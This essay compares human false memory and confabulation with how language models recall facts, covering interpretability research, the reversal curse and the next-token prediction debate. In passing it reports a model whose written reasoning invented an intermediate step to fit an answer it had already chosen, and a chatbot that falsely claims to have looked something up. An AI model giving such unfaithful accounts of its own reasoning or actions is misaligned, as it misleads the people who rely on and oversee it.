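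An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, mentions everyday cases, such as people who can't tell whether they took their medicine or just thought about taking it, and people who tell a joke to the person they heard it from. Another case is unconscious plagiarism, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Suppose a colleague suggests a name for a new café, and Ben forgets the conversation. A month later, while he is trying to think of names, the same one comes to mind. Because it came to him during his own search and he doesn't remember the colleague's voice, he takes it for his own idea. He has the name right but is wrong about where it came from, so if he says "I came up with this", he sincerely makes a false factual claim.

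The student who "remembers" hearing "sleep" makes the opposite mistake, taking something from their own mind for something they were told. This mistake matters more for the comparison with language models, because a person who makes it may present their own invention as a fact they learned. The framework also covers a third possibility, in which someone correctly recalls reading something but forgets that it was in a novel.

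### Why most facts come without a source

Source monitoring is easiest to picture with events, but most of what people state as fact is general knowledge, like the capital of Australia, which they usually don't remember learning. People can even know facts about their own lives without remembering the events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), someone knows they visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child only because their parents later told them.

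The framework suggests a reason for this. A person may have come across the fact about Canberra in an atlas, a news report and a conversation about holidays, which had little else in common. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is therefore a good cue for the answer but a poor one for any particular occasion. People can also forget the source of a fact they came across only once, if the details of the occasion fade before the fact does.

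Experimenters test memory for an item separately from memory for its source. When people must respond at set moments after seeing an item, they can recognise it sooner than they can tell how it was originally presented. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) suggested that ageing may disrupt memory for sources in particular. A later review, *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, reports that older adults do worse than younger ones on both kinds of test, but that the gap is larger for sources. The review links the loss of source memory mainly to poorer performance on tests that depend on the frontal lobes of the brain, which help people plan and control their thinking.

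Ball investigated cases in which people can't recall an item but can still correctly say where it appeared, so the source isn't always the first part of a memory to disappear.

When someone says over dinner that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they usually can't check the claim by going back to where they learned it. They have to rely on how readily the answer comes to mind and whether it fits with other things they know. This weakens one simple argument for a fundamental difference, that people know where their facts come from and models don't. The second of the five tests is about what people do when they state facts in ordinary life, and for most general knowledge they don't have a source in mind. They may still have the more modest ability to tell that they learned the fact somewhere and didn't invent it.

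### When the checking breaks down

Confabulation is also the name of a medical condition in which patients produce false memories and believe them. Doctors sometimes call it "honest lying". StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, associates it most often with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder. It also occurs in Alzheimer's disease, after brain injuries or certain aneurysms, and occasionally in people who are otherwise healthy. The brain damage is usually in the lower or inner part of the frontal lobes. Showing patients evidence against what they have said can lead them to confabulate further as they try to explain the contradiction.

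Doctors distinguish two forms of confabulation. Provoked confabulation is a response to a question. StatPearls gives the example of a patient who is asked who the forty-fourth US president was and gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". In spontaneous confabulation, a patient might begin telling the family, without being asked, about something that never happened, perhaps because events from different times have become mixed up.

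No single explanation of confabulation is generally accepted. Several leading accounts treat it as a failure to control memory, but they differ over where control fails. Patients may specify poorly what they are searching for, so that the wrong memories come to mind, or they may not properly check what has come to mind. The first would be a failure of the front-end control that Maria used at dinner, and the second a failure of the back-end control.

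Most of the evidence for these accounts came from patients' memories of their own lives. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested whether the problem extends to general knowledge. It used false statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark", which many healthy people accept even though they know it was Noah. The wrong item was sometimes closely related to the right one and sometimes unrelated. Patients who confabulated, patients who did not, and healthy people all accepted more false statements when the two were closely related. Both patient groups had more trouble with the related items than healthy people did. But only the confabulating patients were unusually likely to accept statements with an unrelated wrong item.

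This result favours a failure of checking, at least for general knowledge. Participants were given the statements, so they hardly had to search their memories, yet the confabulating patients accepted errors that others caught. However, accepting a false statement isn't the same as producing one, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a poor search also contributes when these patients come up with false facts themselves.

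It also complicates Hinton's comparison. When he says that chatbots confabulate "just like people", he means ordinary people like Dean, who reconstructed real meetings and got details wrong. A clinical confabulator has lost some of the control over memory that ordinary people have. A chatbot that invents an entire article might resemble the patient more than it resembles Dean. That would support Marcus, who said that people rarely make things up wholesale without meaning to, unless they have a disorder. The experiments with healthy people fit his remark fairly well, since most of the errors were additions or changes consistent with what the person had seen, heard or read.

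### How accurate ordinary memory is

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments do not show that memory is inherently unreliable, although textbooks often credit him with showing this. They also argue that he overstated his own results in his summaries. His book contains several examples of remarkably accurate recall. A Swazi herdsman, for example, could quickly recall the exact details of various cattle sales, and one woman remembered two of the strange proper names in "The War of the Ghosts" ten years after her first test. Bartlett's theory also allowed for accuracy, since material that already fits a person's schema does not need to change.

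Outside the laboratory, Wynn and Logie asked 63 students several times in 1998 to recall events from their first days at university. Their accounts changed little, and errors did not build up over time. The events probably mattered to the students, which would have made them easier to remember than a stranger's car accident.

The word lists can also be used to measure accuracy. Students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment recalled 65% of the words, or about 7.8 of the 12 on each list. They added the theme word on 40% of the lists and some other wrong word on 14%. So about 93% of the words they wrote down were right, even though the lists were chosen to mislead them. This figure leaves out the words they forgot, because omitting a word isn't a false claim.

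Repeated recall does not necessarily reduce this accuracy, at least over short periods. *Bartlett revisited* found that people who repeatedly recalled the same word list remembered the studied words at a steady rate. The rate fell sharply when each person learned the list from the previous person's attempt.

None of these figures measures how often people are right about bridges and capitals, since they all concern things people had recently seen, heard or lived through. The 93% also depends on the instructions. Roediger and McDermott told the students to write down only words they were reasonably confident about, and the students would presumably have made many more errors if they had been required to fill in all 12 blanks.

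## How does a language model produce a factual claim?

Psychologists mostly have to infer how a person remembers from what the person says or does, but researchers who run a language model on their own computers can record every number inside it while it answers, change some of the numbers and run it again. They have used this method to trace how a model recalls individual facts, for example when it completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

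### From a name to an answer

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At first the vector depends little on the surrounding text. It then passes through a stack of layers, of which the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In an example from Millière and Buckner, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that works on each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

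new vector = old vector + attention result + MLP result

In a model that writes from left to right, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to compute the probability of every possible next token.

Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) developed what became the standard picture of how this produces a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise it and use the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". On this picture, the model goes through three stages:

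1. Attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name into the vector at its last token, "Merkel".
2. MLPs in the early layers add facts about her to that vector, including her language.
3. The final token, "is", picks up the relation "mother tongue", and attention then draws the matching fact, "German", out of the vector at "Merkel".

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) later measured when information about the relation and information about the subject begin to control the answer at the final token. In four model designs and eight kinds of prompt, the relation took effect in the middle layers and the particular subject only in the late ones. If the Merkel prompt works the same way, the information that the answer should be a language takes effect before the information that it should be German. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers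 have also isolated the information about a relation at the final token and inserted it into other prompts.

### From Dallas to Austin

To complete the Dallas sentence, a model could combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, arrives at "Austin".

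Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for the model's MLPs out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They drew a graph of which features activated which others. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital, and the Texas and capital features together led to "Austin".

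The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activity in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

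This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, much as Maria used the Depression to reach 1932. The model also uses a more direct link from Dallas to Austin in parallel. "Austin" is now highly probable, so the program can pick it as the next word.

### More than one route to a fact

People often took the work of 2022 and 2023 to mean that each fact sits in particular MLP layers. Hochman and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts per model. They ran the Merkel prompt but, at some layers, replaced the vector for her name with the one from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the replaced layers. By repeating this, they found a set of layers for each fact from which they could not remove any layer without losing the answer.

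The vector for the name usually held the information the model needed by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But this nearly always took several layers, which were often not consecutive. The route skipped at least one layer for 33% of the facts in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of the facts, the researchers also found a second, longer route through later layers.

The result may explain why, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023, the best place to edit a fact in a model is often not where other methods locate it. If several layers have to work on a fact in turn, an edit could succeed at any necessary step, regardless of where those methods locate the fact. It is unclear whether models use the second routes in normal operation or whether the routes are leftovers from training.

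Some facts change over time, so the right answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts that specify a year in four models and again found two routes. In one, the year changes the vector for the subject, so that the vector represents, for example, Britain in 2015. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the final token, where the MLPs shift the answer towards the right person. The models used both routes for most questions, and the effects added up. For facts like these, recall involves selecting one of several answers the model has learned.

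### Why similar facts interfere

A model uses the same weights for a vast number of facts rather than storing each one separately. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP works like a key-value memory, in which the incoming vector is the key and what the MLP adds to it is the value. A much simplified version of this memory shows how a model can mix up similar facts.

Suppose a memory holds the birthplaces of two invented people, Anna Berg, born in Oslo, and Anna Borg, born in Bergen. Let k₁ and k₂ be the keys for their names, each of length 1, and v₁ and v₂ the values for the two cities. The memory stores both facts in one grid of weights:

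W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

To look up Anna Berg, we multiply W by k₁. If the two keys had nothing in common, we would get v₁, Oslo. But because the names are similar, suppose that the keys overlap, with k₁·k₂ = 0.8. Then we get

Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.8v₂

The memory still returns Oslo, but Bergen is close behind. If Anna Borg is famous and training has stored her birthplace twice as strongly, the result is v₁ + 1.6v₂, and the memory returns Bergen as Anna Berg's birthplace.

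A real network can keep such keys apart, and training pushes it to do so for names that come up often. The example still suggests why a model might be especially likely to make mistakes about obscure people whose names resemble those of well-known people. Marcus guessed that ChatGPT's claim about the chicken Henrietta came from confusing him with another Gary. That would be a case of this kind, although nobody traced the answer inside the model.

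Researchers disagree about how much unrelated concepts share neurons. Lindsey and colleagues describe the widely held view that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so have to spread each concept over many neurons that also represent others. This is called superposition. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the main evidence for it. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports that Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the neuron "poles" examined had one main function, often with minor related ones. Thezvi considers the work important but parts of it overstated. Even if Cammarata is right, related concepts still share neurons, which is enough for similar facts to interfere with each other.

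### How much of a model researchers can explain

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Others found that features were less clear than they had seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to God.

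Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledged that developers don't understand how language models do most of what they do. Lindsey and colleagues found that even fairly simple answers apparently took an overwhelmingly large graph to describe faithfully. Anthropic's early work focused on mapping models' internal mechanisms, but the company now increasingly applies its methods to practical problems such as detecting unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One method trains Claude to turn its internal activity into sentences that people can read.

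A second limit matters more for the comparison with people. Hochman and colleagues chose prompts that the models had answered correctly with a single token, and the study of dates also examined how models reached correct answers. This work therefore shows much more directly how a model gets a fact right than how it comes to state something false, which is what Marcus and Hinton disagree about.

### The reversal curse

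One well-known kind of failure reveals something about how models store facts. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but it couldn't answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that learn a fact in one order can state it in the other. They used invented celebrities, so the models couldn't have been trained on the facts before. They fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. The model saw each fact in 30 different wordings. They then asked the model about the facts in both orders.

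| Order in training | Correct when the question followed that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because, when the researchers gave the model a description that had always come second in training, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had also seen other facts in both orders.

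In a test with real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they then asked for the child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 models, which had no such privacy training, showed the same pattern.

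The likely cause is that training on the sentence "A is B" adjusts the model's weights to make B more likely after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that nothing in that sentence directly rewards the model for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which one block of weights holds the forward facts and another would have to hold the reverse ones. If the model trains only on forward facts, the second block stays at zero.

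This explanation fits the account of how a model recalls facts internally. The model adds facts to the vector for "Tom Cruise" as it reads his name, and one of them can be his mother's name. To name her son, it would have to add a separate fact to the vector for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that in a model that processes text from left to right, the vector for a subject can't take in a relation that appears later in the sentence.

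### Can training remove it?

Several changes to training reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a different training objective raised accuracy on one task by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes training models on text in both normal and reverse order. It also suggests that the problem may have been hard to notice at first because the web probably contains the most common facts in both directions.

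A model can sometimes reverse a fact if it has also learned related facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, replicated the near-zero result for invented celebrities with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then fine-tuned the model on connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with made-up ones, and it did better than chance on reversed facts. A model that learns "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has another way to get from eagles to birds.

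A model that passes the reversed test may still store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words as well as to continue text. On the invented celebrities, two versions of this method reached 86% and 45% accuracy on reversed questions. Accuracy fell to 0% when the name needed for the answer had never been hidden during training. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple statistical test found nothing distinctive in the difference between them. They concluded that the models had probably learned two separate entries, although their test could have missed a more complicated link.

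### Do people learn facts in both directions?

People find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. Berglund and colleagues mention this, but know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in the models they tested.

In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, people who had learned pairs of words in a fixed order could often recall the first word when shown the second. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, describe the finding as robust overall, though researchers disagreed about whether the link was equally strong in both directions.

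Such experiments can easily train the reverse direction by accident, for instance by showing both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, tried to rule this out by rewarding people for only one direction of each pair. In their second experiment, they also left a one-second gap between the items. People still showed strong evidence of having learned the reverse.

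People seem to get something from learning "A goes with B" that a model doesn't get from ordinary training on "A is B". But people and models may still store facts in the same way. A person who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film can think about the film and its director together, and may remember both "Barrington made that film" and "that film was by Barrington". These could be two separate links, one weaker than the other. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model a similar opportunity by having a model write out inferences from the training texts, including reversals, and then fine-tuning on those as well. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to nearly the maximum.

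The reversal curse is therefore good evidence that models learn facts in one direction under ordinary left-to-right training, and that people often don't. It is much weaker evidence that models and people store facts differently, because nobody has shown that people store a fact as a single entry they can recall in either direction. It also does poorly on the fourth test for a fundamental difference, because changes in training can remove most of the failure.

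### Weights, context and tools

The reversal curse nearly disappears when the fact is in the model's context. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and asked who the director was. Every version of the model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 100% in one and about 97% in the other. Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result when they put all the training texts in the context. The models could reverse a fact in their context, but not one they had to recall from their weights after learning it in only the other direction.

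For this reason, "the model knows that A is B" can mean two different things. When a model answers from its weights, it has to extract the fact from the vector for a name, as in the Merkel example. When it answers from its context, attention can bring in the words from the text. Many answers use both. In the study of dates, for example, a year in the context selected one of several facts in the weights.

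Many chatbots can also search the web. The model writes a search query, another program runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Suppose someone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and the search finds a page saying that she is Tom Cruise's mother. The model then only has to reverse a sentence in its context, which even the smallest GPT-3 model could do. A limit on what a model can recall from its weights may therefore have little effect on what the whole system can state.

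Step-by-step reasoning also changes the process by letting the model write down an intermediate fact and then use it. In the Dallas example, the model had to infer Texas and then Austin within one pass through its layers. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed at such questions because they reached the first fact too late, leaving too few suitable layers for the second. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", "Texas" becomes part of its context, and the next pass can look up the capital from the first layer onwards.

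The steps a model writes out are not always the ones it used to reach its answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had started from the answer it was supposed to reach and made up an intermediate result to fit.

When a system can look things up, its weights still determine whether it searches, what it searches for and how it reads the results, but they no longer have to supply the fact. A chatbot can give the same wrong date for a bridge by inventing it from its weights or by copying it from a website, so anyone comparing its errors with those of human memory needs to know which it did.

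## Does training on next-word prediction settle the matter?

Whether a chatbot takes a bridge's opening date from its weights or from a web page, it writes the date one token at a time, and it learned to do so mainly by predicting text. Some critics think this training settles the dispute. They argue that a system built only to continue text doesn't need facts, and that its true statements are a by-product of people mostly writing true things.

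### Why prediction seems to leave no room for truth

A made-up example shows the force of the argument. Suppose 100 web pages contain the words "The capital of Australia is". On 85 of them the next word is "Canberra", and on the other 15 it is "Sydney". If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" the rest, its average error in pretraining, by the usual logarithmic measure, is

−0.85 ln p − 0.15 ln(1 − p)

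The model's average error is lowest, at about 0.42, when it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.85, the share of web examples with that answer. A probability of 0.99 would be closer to the truth, but would raise the average error to about 0.70. Training would therefore push the probability back towards 0.85, which reflects the web's mixture of truth and error. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that pretraining gives a model no intrinsic preference for truthful language.

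The best-known statement of the argument is the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues compared language models to parrots that put words together by chance. They argued that a language model produces text without communicative intent and without a model of the world or of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Emily Bender, a linguist, told the University of Washington that such a system "has no idea what it's saying".

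A language model may have learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that knowing this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. His claim was about the bare model, and he treated the chatbot built around it as a separate question. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he objected to being read as a reductionist. He wished he had written that many tasks requiring intelligence can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it.

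Shanahan is right that knowing which word is likely to come next differs from knowing a fact, but it doesn't follow that a model knows only which word is likely. Others have described a model's output as a walk on a graph of possible words. That doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of facts either, because the description doesn't specify what determines each step.

### What prediction can produce

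Millière and Buckner regard the argument from next-word prediction as a case of the redescription fallacy, which confuses a system's training objective with what the system does. They add that the argument ignores the training that comes after pretraining. In their 2024 survey, they compare the fallacy to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. Either argument needs evidence that such a system is inherently incapable of the thing in question.

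An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that facts can be useful to a system trained to predict. Li and colleagues, as Millière and Buckner describe, trained a transformer only on transcripts of moves. Researchers could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different piece on one square, the network switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. It had learned to keep track of the board because this helped it predict moves.

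Later research suggested that the network had learned many separate rules of thumb, some of them conflicting, instead of one consistent way of tracking the board. Othello is also a small world with fixed rules, and researchers disagree about whether models trained on ordinary text track the real world in a similar way. In the Dallas experiment, replacing Texas with California inside a model changed its answer to Sacramento, which is some evidence that such models can.

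The Othello transcripts contained only legal moves, whereas the web contains plenty of false sentences. But the example of the 100 web pages assumed that the model couldn't tell the pages apart. Suppose the 85 correct pages come from atlases and the other 15 from joke websites. A model that recognises the difference can predict "Canberra" on the atlas pages and "Sydney" on the joke pages, and bring its average error well below 0.42. Across millions of such pages, it would benefit from tracking what is true and who is likely to get it wrong.

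Even so, that model would continue a joke page with "Sydney". The critics are right that a model has no preference for stating facts, at least when it is fresh from pretraining. But it doesn't follow that such a model has no use for facts, because they can help it predict text.

### What later training changes

Nearly all chatbots go through further training, which may change what the system is for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare this to the history of Play-Doh. It was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but children began to play with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but the basic product is largely unchanged. The three philosophers conclude that Play-Doh really is a toy, while WD-40 is still a water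 displacer that happens to lubricate well.

They compare chatbots to Play-Doh because developers have kept adjusting them to answer questions and give advice. They also ask why anyone would stop at "next-token predictor" when, at a lower level, a model is only multiplying numbers. The usual answer is that developers adjusted those numbers to make the model predict words. By the same reasoning, if developers later adjust the numbers to make it answer questions, it becomes a question answerer too.

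Developers who use people's rankings of a model's answers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers as those people would. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Millière and Buckner think next-token prediction alone seems unsuited to giving a model's internal states the function of representing the world. But they cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that the later training on people's rankings can give them that function, because it favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

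That argument depends on which answers people rank highly. They can rank a wrong answer that sounds right as highly as a correct one, so this training favours accuracy only as far as they can recognise it.

### Do brains learn by prediction too?

Scott Alexander goes further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), arguing that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of description, and that people and models match at each level.

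| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer design process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Main way of learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What this produces | A picture of the world and ordinary steps of thought | The same |
| How the parts do it | Brain cells that track location using doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Helix-shaped patterns of activity that track position in a line of text |

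The helix-shaped patterns come from an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Although this is literally a next-token prediction task, Claude solved it by tracking how many characters the line already had and comparing that count with the expected line length.

Alexander's favourite comparison is with evolution. Our brains exist because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He admits the comparison is slightly inexact, because in his scheme evolution corresponds to the AI companies, not to next-token prediction. The comparison still answers the critics' argument, since it shows that a process can shape a system without being part of what the system does. It also doesn't depend on any theory of how brains learn.

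Alexander's stronger claim, that people are predictors in the same sense as models, does depend on a theory of the brain called predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. He takes his summary of the theory from Wikipedia and calls the resemblance to next-token prediction very close but not exact. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's activity the theory explains. A well-known objection is that a creature that only avoided surprises could sit in a dark, silent room for the rest of its life. Defenders reply that the brain also predicts the state of its own body, so hunger would soon become a surprise.

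Even if the theory is correct, sensations and bodily states are very different from text. If Maria expects one more stair than there is, she finds out when her foot lands. If a model expects "Canberra" and the text has "Sydney", training moves the model towards "Sydney". The critics care about this difference between being corrected by the world and being corrected by a piece of writing. Alexander leaves the contrast between tokens and sensations for another post.

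People also seem to be worse than language models at predicting the next token of a text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that models did better than people on web text, although the models' greater general knowledge may explain some of the difference. If people mainly learned to predict words, one might expect them to be better at it.

The difference between text and sensation matters less for some facts than for others. Most people learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia from something they read or heard, and if that source had been wrong, they would not have discovered the error through everyday physical experience.

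### Two ways of explaining a capacity away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two general strategies for denying that models have mental capacities, one based on their fragile performance and the other on their origins.

Some critics argue that if a model fails a slightly changed version of a task, it has probably just memorised its successes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother dies instead, which looks very much like continuing a familiar text.

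But many healthy people also miss the error about Moses and the Ark, and nobody concludes that they can't understand what they read. A failure is evidence that a capacity is missing only if its absence is the best explanation for the failure. How much failure the capacity allows also matters. A critic who defines understanding so strictly that a single mistake of this kind rules it out has assumed from the start that models lack it.

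One version of the argument from origins holds that training on next-word prediction explains a model's behaviour so well that there is no need to suppose the model has a capacity such as reasoning or recall. This works only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. For example, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, and predicting the word after "The capital of Australia is" is a quiz question, which a model could answer by recalling the fact.

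In the other version, a model's history rules the capacity out. Bender and colleagues infer that language models can't represent a reader's mind because they had no listener during training. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn about people's minds by predicting what they write, or from training on what they prefer. To rule this out, the critic has to assume that only a history of real conversation could give a model this capacity, which is the point in dispute.

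They concede that some arguments based on how a model was trained may succeed. Pretraining texts are full of descriptions of conscious experience, so a model could produce such descriptions without having any experiences. The same argument applies to some factual claims. If a chatbot with no search tool writes "I looked this up yesterday", its training on similar sentences written by people is enough to explain the claim, and there is no reason to suppose that it looked anything up.

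People and models may still have different capacities, even though training on next-word prediction doesn't show that they do. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the modest view that it is sometimes reasonable to attribute undemanding mental states, such as beliefs, to a model. They don't claim that the inner workings of models closely resemble human minds.

### Where the errors should fall

Grzankowski and colleagues also object that explanations from training predict nothing, because whatever a model writes, someone can say afterwards that it was predicting the next token. But two years earlier, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had used the training objective to predict which tasks models would do badly on. The paper compared this approach to explaining back pain by the fact that our ancestors walked on four legs. People walk upright well, but the way their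 ancestors used their bodies still affects where people get pain.

Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. Given some input, the probability of an output is proportional to two things multiplied together:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The probability a model gives an output depends on how well the output fits the input and how common the output is in general. In a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, a coded sentence has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common that decoding is. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give several decodings some chance of being right, and the more common ones will have an advantage.

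In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence saying that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed". Suppose the coded letters fitted "chanted" ten times better, but "changed" was fifty times more likely in such a sentence (both figures are invented). The combined odds would favour "changed" by five to one. McCoy and colleagues are describing the problem a model has to solve, which is Marr's computational level, and don't claim that the model does this calculation. Their results therefore leave open whether people and models use the same procedure.

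The results matched the predictions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The 2024 version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly for the three cipher shifts most common on the web, and fewer than 3% for every other shift. When models counted the words in a list, they were often more accurate if the answer was a multiple of ten.

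The task closest to making an ordinary factual claim was giving the birthdays of public figures. All five models did much better when the name was common in text, although in most tasks the frequency of the input made little difference. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this too, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have come across it in training. Marcus's explanation of the error about Harry Shearer fits the same pattern. If a model has only weakly learned where an actor comes from, it can instead produce a word that often appears near actors' names.

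The models in these tests are now long out of date. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), by the same group, tested o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It did far better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but the pattern remained. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is the rarer task.

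A training objective can therefore support predictions about where errors will occur. Grzankowski and colleagues anticipate such a reply, and say that these predictions come from the separate hypothesis that models match superficial patterns. That doesn't fit this case well, because the only extra assumption McCoy and colleagues needed was that the model had learned its task imperfectly.

McCoy and colleagues predicted only that models would find some tasks harder than others, and they explicitly did not claim that models can't do the harder tasks at all. They also expected similar effects in any system that learns the statistics of text, whether or not it learns by predicting the next word. People show some of the same effects, since they read likely sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the effects are weaker in people, because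 people have to do much besides predict words, but they didn't give people the same tests.

### How the argument does on the five tests

As critics usually state it, the next-word argument fails the first test because it describes how developers train models, not what models are unable to do. Critics could turn it into a claim about a capacity, for instance that a model can't give the true answer when a false one is more common in text. Researchers could test that claim by asking models about popular misconceptions.

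The argument fails the second test because it includes no evidence about people. It assumes that people normally state a fact because it is true, and not just because it comes readily to mind. It also fails the third test, because McCoy and colleagues showed that some answers are harder for models than others, but not that models lack an ability under the same conditions as people.

The fourth test looks more promising, because predicting text is part of what makes something a language model. But the Othello network learned only by prediction, and it came to use facts about the board. Chatbots have also had training besides prediction.

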